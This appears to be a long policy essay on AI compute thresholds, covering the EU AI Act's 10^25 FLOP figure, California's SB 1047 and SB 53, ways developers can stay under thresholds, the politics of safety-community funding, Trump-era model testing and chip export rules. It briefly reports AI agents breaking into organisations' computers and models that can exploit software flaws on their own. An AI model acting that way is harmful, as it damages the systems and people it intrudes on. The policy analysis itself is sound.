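The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes. Models such as GPT-4 fit this plan badly, because customers can put one model to thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of all such "foundation models". The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council of member states, preferred lighter rules, with stricter ones only for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy did not want the Act to regulate foundation models at all, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Any compromise needed a way to tell the most powerful models from the rest.

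### Where 10^25 came from

The earliest documented compute threshold proposed to the negotiators was lower than the one they adopted. *AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023) suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which seven existing models exceeded. Bas wrote it as a position paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. He argued that a separate top tier would spare smaller developers and could justify stricter duties for the few companies in it. He drew explicitly on earlier research, citing *Frontier AI Regulation*, Shavit's paper on inspecting chips and a paper by Sevilla on estimating training compute.

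On 28 November 2023 the Spanish presidency sent member states a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" above 10^26 FLOP of training compute (printed as "10~26"), the figure in President Biden's executive order of four weeks earlier. A second presumption, about reach, applied to models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Nine days later the compute threshold had fallen to 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays this from the news site Euractiv, which had seen the new text. The number of business users had become one of several criteria for judging individual models. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

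No public document names the person who proposed the 10^25 threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary written soon after the deal, reports that the negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. It credits the "Center for AI Governance" with the idea of regulating capable models by compute, but its footnote cites only *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which does not propose a threshold. The commentary also mentions unpublished European Commission proposals that guided the agreement. The figure may have come from those proposals.

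The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people from the safety community presented a compute threshold to the negotiators before they adopted one, and that this community produced most of the technical literature the negotiators could draw on. The choice of 10^25 does not show who proposed it, because it is a round number between two others that were already under discussion. The change from 10^26 may also have had a simple motive. No known model had reached that figure, so the Act would have created an empty category, whereas 10^25 covered GPT-4.

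### Above and below the threshold

Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can meet the resulting duties by following a code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may consider the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the kinds of material the model handles and the number of users. This partly addresses the worry about small but dangerous models, but only if someone identifies them.

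The legislators meant the 10^25 threshold to change over time. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks of what models can do. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### What a factor of ten means

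In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the European and American figures. He assumed that a developer trains on Nvidia H100 chips with 8-bit numbers, gets 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed and pays $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failed attempts, which brings the cost to $10.4 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million on the same assumptions.

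Clark wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and models than it expected.

The early counts support him. In December 2023 the legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought 10^25 was too high, because he knew only of GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models above it. By the end of 2024 there were about 20, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which used Epoch AI's data, while no known model had passed 10^26. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

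If training compute rises fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to rise tenfold, so about 20 models should be above 10^26 in August 2026, roughly as many as were above 10^25 at the end of 2024. This rough projection assumes that smaller developers keep pace with the leaders and that each generation of models takes more compute than the last. The second assumption has already failed at least once. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

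### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on selected data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A covered model that was fine-tuned less than this was a "derivative" of the original.

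The bill went much further than Biden's executive order. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers.

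By Clark's figures, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so the compute and cost tests set almost the same threshold. But Bas cites an estimate that the cost of compute halves about every 30 months. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $52 million after 30 months, and a developer could use about 1.9 × 10^26 before spending $100 million. The cost test would thus have raised the effective threshold each year without anyone deciding to raise it. This would have protected small companies but left larger models unexamined.

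According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that 10^26 might be the size of model needed to cure cancer. The bill would have made such a model more expensive to build but would not have banned it. Wiener defended the number as a clear way to exempt models already known to be incapable of critical harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought training compute was becoming obsolete as a measure because developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also wanted stricter standards for models with a large impact on society, and training compute does not measure that impact.

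The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he contrasted thresholds based on cost and computation with an approach that would "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

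This is a weak argument against using compute at all, because nobody can evaluate the actual risks of every model and a regulator needs some easy way to decide which to examine. But it is a fair criticism of SB 1047, which attached expensive safeguards directly to a compute and cost threshold. The bill also gave California no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

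### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of the compute threshold, but they propose a smaller role for it than SB 1047 did. They would use it to alert regulators to upcoming models and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. Test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. A law may require some precautions based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

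For this purpose, compute has several advantages over a direct measure of risk. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training, while there is still time to prepare. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, the threshold mostly spares universities and small companies. Cloud providers could confirm a developer's figure. Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute to stay below it will generally get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model.

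A filter of this kind can catch a large but harmless model, whose developer then pays for unnecessary tests, or miss a small but dangerous one. The first mistake is tolerable if the tests are affordable and the developer's duties end when the model passes. Most of the technical objections concern the second mistake and challenge the claim that less compute means less danger.

Estimates cited by Pistillo and colleagues imply that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the time of the EU's agreement would need about 10^24 FLOP 30 months later, in mid-2026. The price of compute would also halve over that period, so the cost would fall from Clark's $10.4 million to about $0.5 million.

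Sara Hooker of Cohere wrote in her July 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. She pointed out that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP, so a threshold does not account for them. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' purpose. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. This is a good answer to Hooker as long as regulators do adjust.

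### Four ways under the threshold

Other techniques let a developer stay below a threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the effects of four, using experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, so the figures are rough.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2 per cent better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute |
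| Distillation and other reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to 10 times less training compute |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20 to 76 per cent less training compute |
| More compute per answer | Lets the model work longer on each question | About 100 times less training compute, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer |

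Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on whether fine-tuning counts. If the invented model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP were fine-tuned with another 15 per cent, the total would be 1.035 × 10^26, just above the American threshold, but the main training run alone would fall below it. Biden's order did not make clear whether to include fine-tuning. The EU counts it, against the advice of Heim and Koessler, who would measure only the main training run because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and is hard to track.

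Yet Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the original compute. If 1 per cent more compute can have an effect that large, regulators would have to test the improved model to detect it, because it would not show up in either way of counting compute.

A company other than the original developer may fine-tune a model. Under a draft that the Commission's AI Office published in 2025, anyone who uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a model would become responsible for a model with systemic risk. That much compute would cost roughly $3.5 million at Clark's prices. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that nobody had yet modified a model on this scale.

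Distillation creates a larger gap. If the developer of the invented model keeps it in-house and uses it to train a smaller one with a tenth of the compute, the smaller model's training compute is 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the same guidelines as requiring developers to take the original model's compute into account for distilled versions. Under that interpretation, the smaller model would be well above the threshold.

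Inference compute, the compute used when a model runs, is the hardest problem for the filter because the user can add it after the developer has finished counting. If an answer normally costs one cent, one that uses 100 to 1,000 times the compute costs $1 to $10, which is too much for a free chatbot but very little for someone with one dangerous question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and programming, even larger increases in inference compute can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

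They recommend that the law take inference compute into account. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold rules did so. This is difficult partly because total inference compute mostly reflects popularity, so a weak model with 100 million users can consume more than a strong one with a thousand. The danger depends on how much a model improves when it can work longer on a single question, which only tests that allow it plenty of compute can measure.

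Regulators may also be unable to check the figures they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing rules rely on companies' own reports, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to confirm a reported total or detect an undisclosed training run. Heim and Koessler are still right that outsiders could verify compute, but governments have not built the means to do it.

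Compute still has some use as a filter. The companies with the largest training runs still tend to have the most capable models, and most of these techniques start from a strong model that somebody first had to train. But the objections show that being below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### From initial threshold to fixed number

Nearly everyone who argued for compute thresholds attached conditions to them. Pistillo and colleagues wanted a mechanism for updating the threshold. Bas wanted other benchmarks alongside it, and expected better algorithms to create pressure to lower it and a better understanding of existing models to create pressure to raise it.

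An early version of SB 1047 would have lowered its compute threshold automatically as algorithms improved. The draft of 16 May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, the threshold would have fallen to about 10^25 operations within 30 months. But a developer would have had to predict a model's benchmark results before training it, and might have discovered too late that the law applied. The final bill dropped the link to performance, which gave more legal certainty. It used the fixed number of operations and the cost test, and left it to a state agency to revise the threshold from 2027.

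The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 for longer than its drafters probably expected. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it. No new law was needed, because the Act lets the Commission change the number by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The threshold was unchanged when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

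One reason for the delay may be that there are arguments both for and against raising the threshold. A higher threshold would exempt companies whose models are now ordinary and let the Commission's staff concentrate on the most capable ones. But it would also exempt older models that are no less dangerous than before. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this the "moving target problem" and attributes it to the Act's treatment of systemic risk as something only the most advanced models can have. The paper recommends that lawmakers define systemic risk separately and then state openly which of the risky models they have chosen to regulate.

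Failing to update the 10^25 threshold has done more damage than choosing it. The number was defensible in 2023 as a rough boundary around the leading models. Each year it stays unchanged, it covers more models that regulators have little reason to examine, while better methods produce equally capable models below it. The EU did keep the other parts of the researchers' proposal, since models above the threshold must undergo tests and the Commission can extend the rules to models below it. SB 1047 would have used a number to trigger safeguards directly, without testing the model first.

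### What could replace it

*Beyond FLOPs* (Finn, 2026) observes that every AI policy has to settle which models it applies to, so a policy that dropped compute would still need another threshold. Heim and Koessler considered several alternatives. Risk estimates and capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter. Effective compute is much harder to measure than training compute, because developers would need an agreed way to credit better algorithms. The number of users would identify the models that many people depend on, but nobody knows that number before release.

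A threshold could also move with the technology, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of covered models would then stay manageable without officials regularly updating the threshold. However, one company's enormous run could exempt all its rivals at once, even though their models had not changed.

Another option is to regulate developers instead of models, by applying the law to any company whose annual revenue or spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. Distilling a model or shifting compute to inference would not help a company escape the law, because neither would change those figures much. Companies already keep audited accounts, and the rule could also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

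Revenue is a poor trigger by itself. A start-up might raise $2 billion, spend most of it on chips and train a leading model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with enormous sales might train only a low-risk stock-control program. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover the start-up and exclude the supermarket. But a company could stay below that threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries or booking part of it as something else, and neither threshold would cover a cheap distilled model from a small company.

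A revenue or spending threshold therefore works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. California's later law, SB 53, reserves its heavier duties for developers that have both trained a model above 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in a year. This spares small companies, but it also exempts a start-up with $2 billion and no revenue. A better rule would cover developers that exceed either a compute threshold or a research spending threshold, and release them from the stricter duties when tests show little danger. It would also let the regulator designate developers that fall below both thresholds.

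## 2023 to 2026: the political cost of the ideas' origins

Sara Hooker and Governor Newsom objected to what compute thresholds measure, while other critics objected to the people who proposed such rules and the donors who funded them. The second objection became prominent in October 2023, the month Biden signed his executive order. Several of the first critics to raise it wanted stricter AI regulation.

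### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start in 2022, and included nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

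The first charge was undisclosed influence. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its role. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy staff through a separate foundation. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight wanted to keep fellows from working on any subject in which their funder had a policy interest.

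Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

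The evidence supports a narrower charge than Politico's headline. The placements were public, because Horizon named its fellows on its website, but a voter would have had to trace the money through two organisations. Nobody showed that a fellow had written Open Philanthropy's wishes into a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow worked on licensing, and Senator Todd Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI.

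The evidence of concealment is stronger for Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist whose recommendations resemble parts of the executive order. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying that the proposal was not final. That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, but a weaker one when so many congressional staff had already seen it.

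Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained that the network's concern with human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest. RAND answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

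Congress's later actions do not fit this fear well. Congress has not enacted a licensing scheme for advanced AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Biden's order also dealt with both present and future harms.

The ideas' origins more plausibly did political damage by dividing supporters of AI regulation. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held their own Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights. Raji said a network with more money and better coordination outmatched them. The two sides were competing for the attention of the same few legislators.

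### Ideology, censorship and foreign agents

Critics on the right argued that the safety community wanted too much regulation and had hidden its reasons. In 2024 the standards agency NIST named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced models. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists. It said Christiano believed AI had a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and predicted that safety standards would be used for censorship.

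The article's most concrete evidence was a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, a group it linked to Open Philanthropy. The bill would have let a new agency seize model weights and halt AI development during an emergency. The bill shows how far some people in the movement wanted to go, but the article does not connect Christiano to it and concedes that it was unlikely to pass. Christiano's own proposal, the scaling policy, lets developers continue as long as their safeguards keep up with their models' capabilities.

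His work on dangerous-capability tests also made him an obvious candidate. Someone who expects a catastrophe might still see an ambiguous result as more alarming than a colleague would. Publishing the tests and results addresses this bias better than excluding people for their beliefs, since few specialists in catastrophic risk think the risk is negligible.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, added a charge of censorship to the charge of protecting big companies. In a September 2024 letter to RAND, which the committee released, he claimed that the executive order would let the government decide what Americans can see and share. He noted that RAND had studied misinformation under contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. He also listed Matheny's positions on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

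The contracts and board seats were real, but the order's reporting requirement gave officials no power over what a model could say. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, since its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In other letters that year, quoted by the Washington Examiner, he accused large AI companies of using borrowed staff to shape Biden's policy "from the inside".

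In November Cruz turned to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had by then left Oxford University and become an independent British non-profit. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The law covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation abroad.

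Cruz easily showed that GovAI was trying to influence American policy. Its staff had lobbied in Washington, commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum. That same week, GovAI was co-hosting a conference on frontier safety frameworks in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. His legal case was less clear, because he described GovAI as both the foreign principal and the agent that should register. GovAI said it was aware of his request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

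### Who profits from safety rules?

Raji warned in 2023 that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same charge against Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was frightening people to capture the regulators and that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported the exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53.

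Politico had already traced the personal and financial ties. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz pledged to give away any profit, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. That makes it hard to argue that he funded the research to enrich himself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a separate matter, since the company could profit from rules it believes in.

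Whether a large AI company would profit from regulation depends on the rule. If a licence cost every applicant $20 million, it would take 1 per cent of the annual budget of a company that spends $2 billion, but 40 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. Requiring that licence for all advanced AI work would therefore protect the large company. A rule that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would not have burdened the start-up in 2024, because a run of that size cost about $100 million, twice the start-up's annual budget. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models burden the companies with the most resources and spare their smaller rivals.

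His argument weakens the longer a threshold goes without an update. Once a start-up can afford 10^26 operations, it has to pay the same compliance costs as its much larger competitors, and the charge of regulatory capture becomes more accurate.

The companies also disagreed about licensing in 2023, which complicates the charge. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Opponents of regulation had plenty of commercial interests too. In the 2026 dispute over federal testing, Sacks was a venture capitalist again, and his allies Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg ran companies developing advanced models. These interests are a good reason to check everybody's claims, but nobody can tell from them whether a particular rule is worth having.

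### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors became large political donors in the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes two rival groups. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support light federal regulation. Public First, funded by Anthropic, Amodei and others, spent more than $63 million to support stricter rules.

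Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future were elected, as were 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These totals are weak evidence of either group's influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The clearest contest between the groups was a New York primary in June involving Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. The victory lost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI's staff.

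Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House with help from Public First, so sponsoring safety legislation did not end his career. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups had begun to change tactics before election day because of a backlash in both parties. Both groups mostly avoided direct spending on general election races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

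The spending gave the safety community's candidates money to match the industry's, but much of it came from Anthropic. This made an existing political problem worse, because Sacks could point to an AI company paying to elect the people who would regulate it and its competitors.

### Did the origins sink Biden's order?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, after critics had spent over a year attacking the people who wrote and funded it. The revocation is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because he withdrew dozens of Biden's other actions on the same day, including many unrelated to AI. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy.

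Trump's revocation of the order is weak evidence that its origins counted against it. Suppose he was 98 per cent likely to revoke it if they did, and 95 per cent likely if they did not. Someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely that the origins mattered should then raise that estimate to only about 51 per cent. Other policies that came from the same community provide a better test.

| Policy | Link to the safety community | Outcome | Another explanation |
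|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | RAND staff supplied drafts | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Partisanship |
| Chip controls on China | People from CSET helped design them | Trump kept licensing but loosened the reviews | Rivalry with China, and chip sales |
| US AI Safety Institute | Christiano was head of AI safety | Trump's officials renamed it and kept testing models | National security |
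| California's SB 1047 | Drew on research about compute thresholds | Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024 | Industry opposition and heavy duties |
| California's SB 53 | Drew on frontier safety frameworks | Newsom signed it in 2025 | Lighter duties |

These origins were not enough on their own to defeat a policy. The chip controls' links to Open Philanthropy's grantees are at least as well documented as the executive order's, and Trump's administration could have abolished the controls at any time. They lasted because both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. The two Californian bills came from the same senator and used ideas from the same research. The same governor vetoed the first and signed the second, which asked much less of developers.

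Partisanship and commercial interest are therefore enough to explain the largest losses, but the accusations may still have done smaller damage. They gave opponents a ready story about who was behind a bill and made GovAI and RAND spend time answering a senator. They may also have discouraged officials from hiring people from the movement or citing its work. Such effects would leave little trace in public records. The split with civil rights groups is easier to document and may have mattered more, because it deprived the researchers of potential allies, whereas Cruz would probably have opposed the order anyway.

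### Testing returns under Trump

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. The Trump administration, which had dismissed Biden's safety policies as a burden on industry, began to consider testing models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the plan to the approval of new drugs. Nusca (2026) noted in *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* that officials now spoke more of immediate threats to national security than of existential danger.

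Under the draft order, companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and technology executives were already travelling to Washington when he called off the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) attributes the change to calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president could make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft order.

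Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. It would give the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The order expressly rejects any mandatory licence or permit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's admission that AI was a threat but said the order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans, California Insider reported.

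These events are a rough test of whether ideas recover once their sponsors change. By May 2026 Trump's own officials were sponsoring pre-release testing. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists supported them, signing a letter that asked the president to test and approve powerful models before release, which is stricter than anything in Biden's order. Opponents still got the draft postponed. Their reported arguments concerned delay, licensing and China, so the commercial objection remained even though the sponsors had changed.

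The timing also makes it less likely that the change of sponsors was the main cause of the revival. Trump's officials had been in power for more than a year before they considered such an order. The legal news site Mondaq (2026) names Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the catalyst. Both models could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. A visible danger brought testing back, and new sponsors probably made it easier for Republicans to accept. The danger and the new sponsors were both present by then, so their effects are hard to separate.

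Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more firms access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. This might reflect lingering hostility to Anthropic, or officials may have reacted more strongly to Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

After AI agents broke into several organisations' computers over the summer, the administration turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its main provisions. Companies would monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an external auditor. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump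 Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that an independent board committee would review the results.

Much of this resembles the frameworks that METR encouraged companies to adopt in 2023, but the provisions omit METR's central idea, which was to name capabilities at which a company must stop. The accord has no legal force, so Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

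The June order and the accord therefore restored testing and oversight, but not the compulsory reports that Biden's order required. The June order selects models by classified tests instead of compute. It went further than Biden's order in one respect, because it offers the government access to the model itself, though a company can legally refuse.

### Disclosure, allies and money

In 2023, Skaggs proposed full disclosure of who pays the fellows. This is easy to do and right in principle, since a senator's staff and constituents should know who pays the person explaining a bill. It would also have spared Alstott an embarrassing email. Disclosure can separate the complaint about secrecy from the complaint about the policy, but it does not end the accusations. The Washington Examiner mentioned the transfer of Moskovitz's Anthropic stake in an article that still presented his funding as a possible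 conflict of interest.

Stretton's rule would go further and bar fellows from working on subjects that interest their funder. Applied strictly, it would stop Open Philanthropy from paying for AI specialists to work on AI, which was the purpose of the programme. A compromise would let fellows explain the technology but leave drafting to permanent staff.

Broader coalitions look more promising after 2026, when Bannon and Sanders both wanted the government to do more about AI. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found that 79 per cent favoured government tests before release. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but the exit poll points the same way. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is also supposed to consult religious and public interest groups, according to Associated Press'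 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

But these allies want different things. Some worry about jobs, others about children or nearby data centres, and a bill broad enough for all of them may contain little about dangerous capabilities. Even Leading the Future recommends a broad coalition, since AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The same rule lets 41 senators block a bill, so an industry group risks less by giving that advice than it might seem.

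More varied funding would reduce the dependence that made the accusations so easy to make. A think tank that gets almost all its money from one donor, as CSET did at first, cannot easily show that it would have reached the same conclusions without that donor. Money from Anthropic would not solve this problem, because it replaces a philanthropist with a company that has a stake in the policy. Universities or foundations with different priorities would be better sources. Competing funders would also help counter donors' tendency to choose researchers who already agree with them, which is a subtler problem than bribery.

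Zwetsloot hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary once government offices employed enough experts. The federal centre that tests AI models had moved away from that goal by November 2026. It had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

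## 2025 to 2026: chip controls are loosened, traded and redesigned

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend its chip controls to the whole world. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and the chance of getting one depended on the country's tier. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could still expect refusal. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were in a middle tier with capped imports.

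Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts the cap at a combined total processing performance of 790 million per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 20,000 chips behind the invented model would have used 40 per cent of a country's allowance. A single customer could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

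The rule also covered models, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training run without needing the chips. Developers needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order had only required developers to report models above that threshold, but now the government could refuse to let them export the weights. Weights that a developer had already published were exempt.

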